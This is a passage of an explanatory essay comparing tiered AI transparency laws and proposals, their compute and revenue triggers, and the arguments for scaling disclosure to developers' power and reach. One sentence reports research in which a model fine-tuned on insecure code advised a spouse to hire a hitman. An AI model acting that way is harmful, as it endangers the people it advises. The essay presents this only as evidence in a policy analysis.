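# Scaling transparency obligations for AI developers and systems to their power and reach

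## What a tiered disclosure rule is made of

A tiered disclosure rule requires more information for some companies or systems than for others, according to a stated test. Regulators of food and company shares have used such rules for decades, but they are recent in artificial intelligence. The European Union included one in its AI Act of 2024, California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026, and members of the US Congress have drafted more. Under each of these laws, a company that trains powerful AI models must disclose certain information about them to the public or the government, and heavier duties apply to companies or models above a further threshold.

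The American laws took their present shape after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That bill would have put duties on model developers, the firms supplying their computing power and auditors. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law built mainly on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found broad agreement that a developer should write and publish a safety framework (an account of how it assesses and limits severe risks), test its models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks it finds. The differences were in which companies, models and harms each one covered.

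### The five parts

A tiered disclosure rule has five parts, and the first three determine its coverage. The trigger is the quantity or judgement that decides which tier applies, such as computing power, revenue or number of users. The threshold is the value of the trigger at which a duty begins. The counting rule sets which companies or sites the regulator adds together before comparing the total with the threshold. The other two parts are the duty, which is what the company has to disclose and to whom, and the consequence of breach.

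The menu labelling rule in the United States has all five parts. Since May 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required chain restaurants to print calories beside the standard items on their menus. The trigger is the number of locations, and the threshold is 20. Locations count together if they trade under the same name and sell substantially the same food, whoever owns them. The duty is to print calories and to keep fuller nutrition information for customers who ask. If a restaurant fails to comply, its food is "misbranded" under federal food law, and the government can go to court.

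Whom a threshold covers depends largely on how the law counts. A family that owns one franchised burger shop has to list calories on its menu because at least nineteen other shops share its name. If Congress had counted by owner instead, many franchised shops would have been exempt, even with the threshold still at 20.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same structure, with two tests applied in sequence. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, whether a developer is covered at all depends on the computing power that went into its model, and whether it belongs in the upper tier depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold is $500 million, including revenue from affiliated companies. Every covered developer must publish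 a transparency report describing a new model's uses and limits when it releases the model. Upper-tier developers must also publish a safety framework. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The penalty can affect how much force a duty has, and penalties vary far more than duties do across New York's law, California's law and a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act. For a company just over New York's revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, with no increase for repeat offenders, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would set the maximum at $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so a single violation left uncorrected for a year could cost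 a company $365 million.

Counting rules also go wrong in small ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds a developer's revenue and spending to those of its affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it "through" an intermediary. The definition does not mention direct control, so read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent company owns outright, which is probably the opposite of what the sponsors intended. Adding the words "directly or indirectly" would fix this.

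### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is the product of training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, against a body of data until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A system, which is what people use, combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and perhaps access to files or the web. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on GPT models. Thousands of systems can use the same model, and the company running a system can replace the model without changing anything its users see.

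A developer is an organisation that trains a model, and a deployer is one that offers a system built on a model, whether or not it trained that model. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, while a bank that builds a customer assistant on OpenAI's model is only a deployer. New York's law places no duties on that bank, however many customers it has, because the law's definition of a developer excludes companies that merely use, license, host or build on other companies' models, as DWT explains. CSIS notes that California's SB 53 also applies only to developers.

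The division between developers and deployers is less clear when a company trains an existing model further. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning (additional training that adapts a model to a task or style). A company that began as a deployer could therefore come close to being a developer, depending on how a regulator interprets the word "trained".

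In everyday use, "frontier model" means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so which models qualify changes every few months. In the American statutes, it means a model whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, a threshold that stays fixed until lawmakers amend it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. CSIS defines FLOPs as operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed, but the statutes count the total operations used in training. A threshold in operations per second would regulate hardware instead.

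To count as a frontier model in law, a model must both exceed the compute threshold and be a foundation model. The FRONTIER Act and the three state laws define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only forecasts weather would not qualify, even if it exceeded the compute threshold. KPMG judges that only a few companies may meet the thresholds today but that the number could grow quickly between now and 2030. If it does, the legal category will include models that people in the field no longer call frontier.

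### Capability, market power and reach

People who call for stricter duties on "powerful" AI companies may mean any of three things. Capability is what a model can do, as shown by tests or estimated from a proxy such as training compute. Market power is a company's ability to set terms because its customers or rivals lack good alternatives. A company can have a large revenue without it. Reach is how many people or organisations use or depend on a system, and for what. The largest AI companies tend to have all three, so the differences are easier to see in smaller, invented cases.

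A start-up of forty people might have capability without market power or reach if it trained a model that can break into well-defended computer networks but had no customers and had shown the model to nobody. A firm that sells the only transcription software a small country's courts accept would have market power and little else. Its model is years behind the best and a few hundred clerks use it, but the firm can charge what it likes because the courts cannot go elsewhere. A free keyboard app that uses a tiny model to suggest the next word to 200 million people might have only reach. Any of them could install a rival's app in a minute, but a fault in the suggestions would affect more people than anything the other two companies do.

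New York's law would cover the start-up only if its training run had crossed the compute threshold, and it would not cover the transcription firm or the keyboard app. Without $500 million in revenue, the start-up would stay in the lower tier, and it would not have to publish a transparency report until it released the model. This may well be the right result for a law about catastrophic risk, which New York defines in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would be a poor result for a law about fair dealing with captive customers or about errors that spread through a whole population.

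Capability can attract government attention well before a system has many users. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House, which until then had firmly favored deregulation, briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before release. Anthropic is a large company, so the example doesn't fully separate capability from company size, but officials were worried about the model's ability, not the size of its audience.

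### Three audiences for a disclosure

Information can go to the public, to a regulator in confidence, or to users at the point of use. The menu rule has a version of each. Customers see the calorie figure when they order, any customer can ask for the fuller nutrition sheet, and the FDA can require the restaurant to hand over the analysis behind its numbers.

Under AI laws, developers usually make public disclosures by publishing documents on a website. Outside researchers, journalists and competitors can check a published document against what the company does, but they can also misuse it, so the laws allow some redaction. New York lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if they describe and justify the cuts where possible and keep the full text for five years.

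Confidential filing suits material that a company would otherwise water down or that might help an attacker. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, an upper-tier developer in New York must send the state's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The department must provide a secure channel for these summaries. Illinois uses both publication and confidential filing for the yearly outside audit that its law requires upper-tier developers to commission. KPMG reports that the public gets a summary and a redacted copy, while any unredacted report the state holds is exempt from public-records requests. The weakness of confidential filing is that citizens have to trust the regulator to read what it receives.

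Disclosure at the point of use is for people who will never look for a safety framework. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless that is already obvious. Such a duty naturally applies to systems rather than models, because a model on its own has no screen to show a notice on. The three state laws rely on developers' websites and government filings, and their main disclosure duties do not include such notices.

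### The laws as they stand in December 2026

The state statutes all use training compute to determine which developers they cover, and revenue to determine which of those move up a tier. The EU's rules for general-purpose models start at a lower compute threshold. They also let a regulator designate a smaller model for the stricter tier if it meets stated criteria for what the Act calls systemic risk.

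| Law | Date in force | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Training compute, then revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | Training compute, then revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted mid-2026; audit duty from 1 January 2028 | Training compute, then revenue |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 2 August 2025 | Training compute or designation |

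Congress could override the American rules in this table. Pre-emption is the power of a federal statute to override state law on the same subject, and all three federal proposals now in circulation would use it to some degree. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its effect on laws already passed is less clear. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override existing statutes such as the one in Illinois, but a critic quoted in the same article said that it would trade away "existing and future" state protections.

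The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, reworks part of that draft with narrower pre-emption. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause targets the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes, despite the word "new". States would keep their power to regulate deployers and users, so a state disclosure rule based on reach could survive where one based on training compute would not. LegiScan's *US HB9925*, a bill-tracking page, lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

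Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from Reuters in mid-September, when no text was public. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stopped. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told the reporters that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

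The Democrats then won both chambers. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them, so the current texts are better read as drafts for 2027 than as laws about to pass. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported on 23 November that Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, has promised to move bipartisan AI legislation that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading companies.

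President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws it considers onerous. DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a challenge. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so until a court or Congress acts, developers must comply with each state law as it takes effect. New York and California both let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own, once the state has accepted the federal standard as roughly as strict or stricter.

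## Whether disclosure duties should grow with power and reach

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have decided that some developers should disclose more than others. Four arguments support that decision. The answerability argument is that anyone with power over other people must be answerable to them. The harm argument is that a more capable model can do more damage. The dependence argument concerns people who rely on a system they can neither judge nor leave. The cost argument is that a report costs a small company about as much to prepare as a large one, so it is a smaller burden for the large one.

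Whoever drafts a rule has to know which of these it relies on, because they favour different triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to state the outcome they want and choose the threshold with that outcome in mind. Governor Newsom requested the report in the month he vetoed SB 1047.

### Power that must answer to the people under it

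The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He argues that when someone uses power to govern and the stakes are high, justifying it requires fair procedures and the right to be in charge, as well as good results. From this he derives a publicity requirement, under which any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether the procedures are fair and the powerful have that right.

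Lazar gives the example of a town that picks 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record of the result. One of them orders you to pick up some litter, but you have no way of knowing that the lottery chose him. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

The requirement gets stricter as the stakes rise, and Lazar applies it to companies as well as governments. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The head of the company that makes it could change bail decisions across many jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. In the past, anyone who wanted to do that had to go through legislatures or courts. Small effects can also add up. A platform's decision to promote or bury one post matters little to the person who wrote it, but the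 same policy applied to everyone can change public debate.

The answerability argument therefore supports reach as a trigger, and also market power where people have no alternative. Its support for capability is weak, because a start-up with a dangerous model that it has shown to nobody does not yet govern anyone. In a later lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar does ask what could democratically authorise AI labs to pursue such a disruptive technology at all. That question concerns permission to build, and disclosure alone would not settle it.

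Lazar also wants companies to disclose different information from what the current laws require. They would explain which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike and which people are responsible for its decisions. He does not think a technical account of the model's inner workings is necessary. A safety framework about catastrophic risk would contain little of the information he wants.

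A company might reply that it governs nobody because its users agreed to its terms. Lazar answers that people who share their data also expose others who never agreed, and that consent counts only when refusing is a reasonable option. This is convincing for a service that people need for work and cannot get elsewhere, but less so for a chatbot with several close rivals.

A more damaging objection is that seeing how a company uses its power does not give anyone the means to stop it. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency, several of which concern disclosure that is only for show. Exposure works through shame, so it has little effect on an organisation that bad publicity cannot hurt. Data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness. A company can also comply in a way that defeats the purpose, for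 example by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), that openness removes secrecy but may do little about deception, which does more to destroy trust.

These problems probably get worse as companies grow. The largest companies can best withstand embarrassment, and they have the staff to produce documents too long for anyone to read in full. A tiered rule could therefore change the largest companies' behaviour least, even though it requires the most paperwork from them.

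The objection is right about publication alone, so a rule also needs consequences. Gillian Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) proposes a national register of frontier models, with penalties for developers that submit incomplete or fraudulent entries and for businesses that buy a model without checking that it is registered. The government could also suspend a registration to stop a model's use quickly. Developers could then lose business customers, which would be much harder to ignore than bad press.

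### Greater capability and greater possible harm

The harm argument has three premises. A more capable model can do more damage if it fails or if someone misuses it. Outsiders cannot estimate that damage without information the developer holds. If they get that information early enough, they can act to reduce the damage. Together, these premises support using a model's capability to trigger disclosure duties, whatever the developer's revenue. Reach matters less, since a single malicious user could cause a disaster.

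Hadfield argues for a register mainly because outsiders lack information about AI models. A regulator can buy a car, take it apart and test it using published physics and engineering. Academic researchers cannot rebuild the largest AI models, and trade secrecy hides how developers make them. Even the developers cannot fully predict what their models will do. She cites the finding that a model trained further on examples of insecure computer code wrote insecure code and also advised an unhappy spouse to hire a hitman.

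Her register would start at the point where the government's knowledge runs out, which may not be the point where models become dangerous. The case for it therefore depends less on how dangerous one believes AI to be. When she and two colleagues first proposed the register in July 2023, they suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI threatens human existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks that idea is ridiculous and that regulation will hold back innovation. If the government cannot tell who is right, it has a reason to collect evidence.

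Small developers can also do great harm, and critics of tiers sometimes raise this as an objection. It is a serious objection to tiers based on revenue, because a start-up below New York's revenue threshold would not have to publish a safety framework, however dangerous its model was. It does not apply to tiers based on capability, because a small company with a dangerous model would be in the top tier.

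Dangerous abilities also spread quickly from the leading companies to others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, disclosures by the leaders give early warning of what other developers will soon release. That is a good reason to ask the leaders to disclose first, but not to ask only them.

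Another objection is that disclosure can add to the danger, because details of the most capable models would be most useful to an attacker or a rival. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies' openness, Google chose not to disclose how much computing power it used. Google said the figure, combined with details of the model's design and training data, could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help bad actors reverse-engineer its methods.

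Some details may well be unsafe to disclose, but companies have shown that they can disclose a good deal safely. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their models from theft, which one would expect them to be especially careful about. Google and Anthropic were among the eight, although both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

Where publication would be dangerous, a developer can still disclose the information to the government in confidence. Hadfield compares this to the commercial details that companies already give to tax authorities. Lazar compares it to an army, which should explain its use of AI to elected representatives in a secure setting, though it would never explain it to the enemy.

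### Users who cannot judge a system or leave it

Most people who use an AI system cannot test it for errors or bias, and some cannot stop using it. The dependence argument relies on both conditions. If users could judge a system, they would avoid the bad ones, and if they could leave easily, companies would have some reason to compete for their trust. When users can do neither, their choices put little pressure on the company to be open, so that pressure has to come from the law.

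Customers' inability to leave a supplier is a matter of market power. Their inability to judge a system affects more people as the system spreads, so it is a reason to tie disclosure duties to reach. The argument does not depend on capability. The courts in the transcription example are stuck with their supplier even though its model is outdated.

The Transparency Index offers some evidence that buyers with more expertise and bargaining power get more information. Companies that sell their models mainly to businesses had an average final score of 68 out of 100, compared with 30 for companies that serve both businesses and consumers and 23 for mainly consumer companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses building on another company's model want assurances about it because they take on its risks. The groups are very small, with four, seven and two companies respectively, and one of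 the four business sellers, Amazon, scored only 39.

Disclosed information is of little use to people who cannot judge it. Ananny and Crawford object that transparency puts the burden on individuals to find information, interpret it and work out why it matters. *Transparent to whom*, an article on algorithms in public and private organisations, concludes that algorithms are not held accountable unless they have a critical audience.

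Users do not need to read a disclosure, however, if someone competent reads it for them. Few diners could check the analysis behind a calorie figure, but the FDA can. Whether anyone competent reads an AI company's disclosures depends partly on the company's reach. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users attracts journalists, academics and lawyers. The transcription firm probably doesn't, so it might achieve nothing by publishing its error rates on a website. It would do more good by sending them to the officials who run the courts.

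### The fixed cost of reporting

Suppose a yearly disclosure report costs every company $1 million in staff time, testing and legal review. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on the report, while a company with $10 million would spend 10 percent, which might be its entire profit. Researchers have measured the actual cost of similar duties for companies listed on stock exchanges.

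The cost argument supports using revenue as a trigger, not capability, market power or reach. It also depends on the cost being fixed. If more capable models need more testing, a small developer with a very capable model could pay more than a big company with a less capable one.

Even with a fixed cost, the argument is weaker than it seems. A million dollars spent on a report could have been spent on something else, whether the company is large or small. The report is worth requiring if it does more good than the money would have done elsewhere. For instance, if it gave each user of a system ten cents' worth of protection, its benefits would equal its cost at 10 million users, whatever the developer's revenue.

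Revenue helps show whether a duty might drive a company out of business or stop it from starting. That is a good reason to offer small companies a shorter form or help with the cost, but it justifies a complete exemption only if the information they would not disclose matters little.

A tiered disclosure rule favours small companies on cost, so a flat duty would protect incumbents more. Some critics still argue that tiers protect incumbents, because large companies can afford lawyers and may turn their top-tier status into a mark of trustworthiness that smaller rivals lack. The argument about trustworthiness is plausible.

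The opposite complaint is that tiers penalize growth, since a company takes on the whole cost as soon as it crosses the threshold. How much this matters depends on where the threshold is. A company that keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue needs another $5 million in revenue to cover a $1 million duty. At a threshold of $500 million, that is 1 percent growth, which a company that doubles its revenue every year achieves in less than a week. The same $5 million is 50 percent growth at a threshold of $10 million, and the owners might sensibly decide to stay small.

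### How open the most powerful companies are without compulsion

A law that demanded more disclosure from the most powerful companies might change little if they already disclosed the most. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the third edition of the Transparency Index, published in December 2025. Researchers based mainly at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT drew up its 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

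The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on their leading models. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately, agreed 89 percent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by about ten points on average. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and have no score.

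| Company | Score out of 100 | Main customers |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both |
| Google | 41 | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both |
| Meta | 31 | Consumers |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | Both |

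The average score was 41, and the most powerful companies were not the most open. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, all members of an industry safety body called the Frontier Model Forum, came fourth to seventh and ninth. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. xAI, which the researchers included because its model was at the technical frontier, tied for last.

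IBM is very large, so size alone does not make a company secretive. But IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers, were building comparatively cheap models. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Companies like these probably have fewer secrets that a leading rival would want, and more to gain from advertising their openness.

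Companies were especially secretive about the quantities a tiered rule might use as triggers. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power their final training run took, and the developers whose models probably used the most were the least open about it. No company gave detailed usage figures for its leading model. A regulator that wants to sort developers by training compute or by reach will therefore have to make them report those figures.

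Much of what the companies did publish was hard to check, as critics of superficial transparency would expect. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately reported how much the test material overlapped with the training data, although such overlap can inflate scores. Only four published the results of risk tests when they released their models.

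The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell to 41 from 58 in 2024. That drop overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, tightened others and scored a different set of companies. Still, seven of the nine companies that appear in both editions lost points, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

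The scores are an imperfect guide for lawmakers. Every indicator counts the same, so a company gains as much by disclosing its water use as by publishing its risk tests. Anthropic and OpenAI did much better on risks and safeguards than on data and computing power, so an index about catastrophic risk alone would rank them higher. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could reveal facts outsiders would not have found.

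The index mostly covers models that companies had released by May 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or California's law applied, so it shows what companies did voluntarily and not how they have responded to those laws since. Bommasani and colleagues also found "systemic opacity" in key areas, but that is not independent confirmation, because Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and helps lead the index.

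The index supports mandatory disclosure more strongly than it supports scaling duties to power and reach. Stanford HAI attributes the differences in openness mainly to how much each company chooses to value it, and a law that relies on such choices will miss some of the companies that matter most. But the least open companies included Midjourney, which is much smaller than Google or Meta, so the problem is not confined to the largest companies.

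### One flat duty for everyone

The main alternative to a tiered rule is a single duty for every developer. This would be simpler to write, and developers could not avoid it by staying under a threshold. It would also cover small developers with dangerous models and give researchers comparable information about every company.

A flat duty is weak because the same report has to suit every developer. In a market with 1,000 developers, five of them large, requiring a $1 million report from each would cost $1 billion, and the 995 small developers would pay all but $5 million of it. Lawmakers would be under pressure to replace the report with something small companies could afford, such as a $10,000 form. The total would fall to $10 million, but the public would learn much less about the five largest developers. Requiring the form from everyone and the full report from only those five would cost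 $15 million.

This combination keeps most of the advantages of a flat duty. A short form might ask for the same information as Hadfield's register, although hers would cover only frontier models and only the government would see it. Developers would list the computing power and data behind a model, its size, the tests they had run, and what they knew of its abilities and risks. They would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. She hopes the burden would be light for both large and small developers, and a well-run company should already know most of the answers.

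Requiring a short form from every developer would also help the regulator apply the higher tier. The form could cover training compute and user numbers, which most companies now keep private, and the regulator could use the answers to identify which developers owed a full report. Without the form, it would have to rely largely on developers to report that they had crossed a threshold.

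## Choosing capability as the trigger

A law that scales disclosure to a model's capabilities needs a way to measure them. Most of the laws in force do this indirectly, by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. A regulator could instead test each model for the abilities that worry people. Counting operations is much easier than testing abilities, but the count has become a less reliable guide to ability since lawmakers chose it.

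### How training compute came to stand for capability

Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text and adjusting its weights to improve the predictions. Researchers found that the average error, called the loss, falls at a fairly steady rate as developers add computing power and data, a pattern known as the scaling laws. As Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a lower loss also went with better performance on useful tasks, so a company could roughly forecast a model's abilities before paying to train it. A regulator who knew the amount of computing power and data could make the same forecast.

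Large training runs also needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so few companies could attempt them and governments could keep track of those that did. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on regulating frontier models in summer 2023, pointed out that the largest models then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A threshold at that level would exempt small developers without a separate rule.

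President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the three state laws kept the threshold. The EU set a lower threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer has to persuade the European Commission otherwise to avoid the stricter tier.

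The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also use a lower compute threshold to help decide which models are general-purpose. A model usually qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission thought it infeasible to list the abilities that make a model general-purpose. It called compute an "imperfect proxy" but preferred it because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate. One exception is a model that can only transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, so the transcription firm in the earlier example would be outside these rules.

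### Estimating the number of operations

For a language model that uses all of its parameters (its weights) on every token, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

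Under the formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations. This is 20 percent above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the American one. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would train the example model in four weeks. A company that rents out the chips would have records of most of these figures, which outsiders could check.

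The estimates are rough, and the Commission accepts a figure that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. For the example model, a developer could report 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith, which is within that margin but below the threshold.

Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so P must count only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time would also need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. Using the full trillion in the formula would give a result ten times higher, above the American threshold.

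### What the formula misses

The formula describes pretraining, but developers now get much of their progress from other stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all. A comparison of several OpenAI models by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shows how much capability the stage can add. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over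 GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

A law can count the compute used in this stage too. The Commission includes any compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. This corrects the count, but a single total weights all operations equally, even though a million operations of reinforcement learning may add much more ability than a million of pretraining.

The same difficulty affects companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, as a guide, such a company takes on a developer's duties in the EU if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 4 × 10^24 operations. A company might make the model considerably more capable with far less compute.

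Compute used after training is harder to account for. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, 20 independent attempts give it an 88 percent chance of at least one success without further training, and a program that can recognise a correct solution can then pick it out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's emerging code all omit this kind of compute. It suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons for longer. That hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and the real figure will vary by task. Extra attempts help much less on tasks where a right answer is hard to recognise.

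Producing synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model, can take more compute than training on it. A 400-billion-parameter model that writes 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, uses 8 × 10^24 operations. If the developer keeps the best trillion tokens, training the 100-billion-parameter model on them takes only 6 × 10^23 operations. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including any output the developer discards. It does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may look like any other public text.

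In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", often with a small fraction of the computation. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training operations toward the student's total, so a student trained with 5 × 10^24 operations can stay below the EU threshold even if its teacher took 2 × 10^26. But if the teacher's operations were counted, a tiny model distilled from it to suggest words on a phone would wrongly be placed in the top tier.

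Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the number needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25 in three and a half years. The research behind such savings can use a lot of compute, but the Commission does not count experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them.

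These gaps may already be large enough to matter. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many of them far fewer. If he counted operations as the state laws do, most of that year's models from a leading developer are not legally frontier models. But he may have counted differently, since the report describes his figures as totals for single training runs. Anthropic would also still be a covered developer if even one of its models had crossed the threshold.

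### Pretraining loss as a trigger

A law could use a model's loss as the trigger instead of the compute used to train it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity (another way of expressing the loss) as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki wanted developers to hold back until they could better understand and monitor their models, but lawmakers could use the same measure to decide who has to disclose.

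Loss improves on compute in one way, because it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm or better data, even if the developer uses no more compute. But loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning at all. A loss threshold set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would put GPT-4.5, the weaker model, in the upper tier and leave out o3. Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He adds that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

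Companies' figures are not directly comparable either. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's perplexity per token is lower for reasons unrelated to ability. A regulator could instead measure every model's error per character on the same text, but it would need text that no developer had trained on.

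### Three tests for choosing a trigger

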